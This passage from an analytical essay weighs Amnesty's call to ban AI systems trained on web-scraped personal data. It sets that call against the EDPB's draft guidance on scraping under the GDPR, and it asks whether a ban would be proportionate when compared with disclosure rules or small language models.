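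The draft still limits how companies can use scraped data. The law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande notes that being public does not in itself give developers a legal ground for using data, and that the rules also apply to developers who acquire datasets someone else scraped. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, incidentally collecting sensitive data, such as health information, can be lawful, but only if the developer has concrete safeguards before, during and after training.

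The board's position is incompatible with a rule that scraping always requires consent. It is much closer to Amnesty's narrower definition, in which the lack of protection for personal data makes scraping unlawful. The remaining disagreement is over whether safeguards can be good enough. Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026) points out that the board admits that developers may not know what they have collected, and that a model cannot easily unlearn it. Both admissions support Amnesty's case. The US privacy group EPIC has told the board to "go further". The consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026.

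Amnesty has a partial answer to the point about legitimate interest. Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies' responsibility to respect human rights goes beyond compliance with national law, so scraping could satisfy the GDPR and still fall short of that responsibility. But European law also requires an assessment of whether an intrusion is necessary and how it affects people's rights. Amnesty needs to show why its own test gives a different result, and it mentions legitimate interest only once, as one of several factors that may determine whether there is a violation. Its examples of official action do not explain the difference either. Italy's regulator had accused OpenAI of breaking privacy law, Poland's was investigating, and a Munich court had ruled against the company over copyright in music.

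### Would a ban be proportionate?

More than a billion people use AI, and the ban would apply to systems that companies have already built, so it would interfere with rights as well as protect them. Amnesty says freedom of expression includes the right to seek and receive information, and many people now use chatbots for that. Amnesty also says any restriction on this right must be necessary and proportionate, but it does not apply this test to the ban.

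The number of users is not a complete defence, because many of the people whose data companies scraped may never have used a chatbot, and benefits to users do not amount to consent from everyone else. The difficulty of removing data from a trained model also supports a strong remedy, since a rule that governs only future scraping would leave existing models as they are.

Amnesty's main answer is that people could have generative AI without mass scraping. It points to small language models, which are often specialised and trained on local or industry data, and says they are more accurate and use fewer resources. This supports Banerji's claim that the current design is a choice. But Amnesty also says that most large commercial systems "cannot function without web scraping", so the alternative is a different and usually narrower product. Using a small model doesn't guarantee consent either,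 because developers can also train one on scraped personal data.

The briefing also asks states for less drastic measures, including laws that force companies to disclose how they collect training data and to assess human rights risks before releasing a system. Amnesty does not explain why states should ban existing products before finding out whether disclosure, filtering and enforcement of privacy law would be enough.
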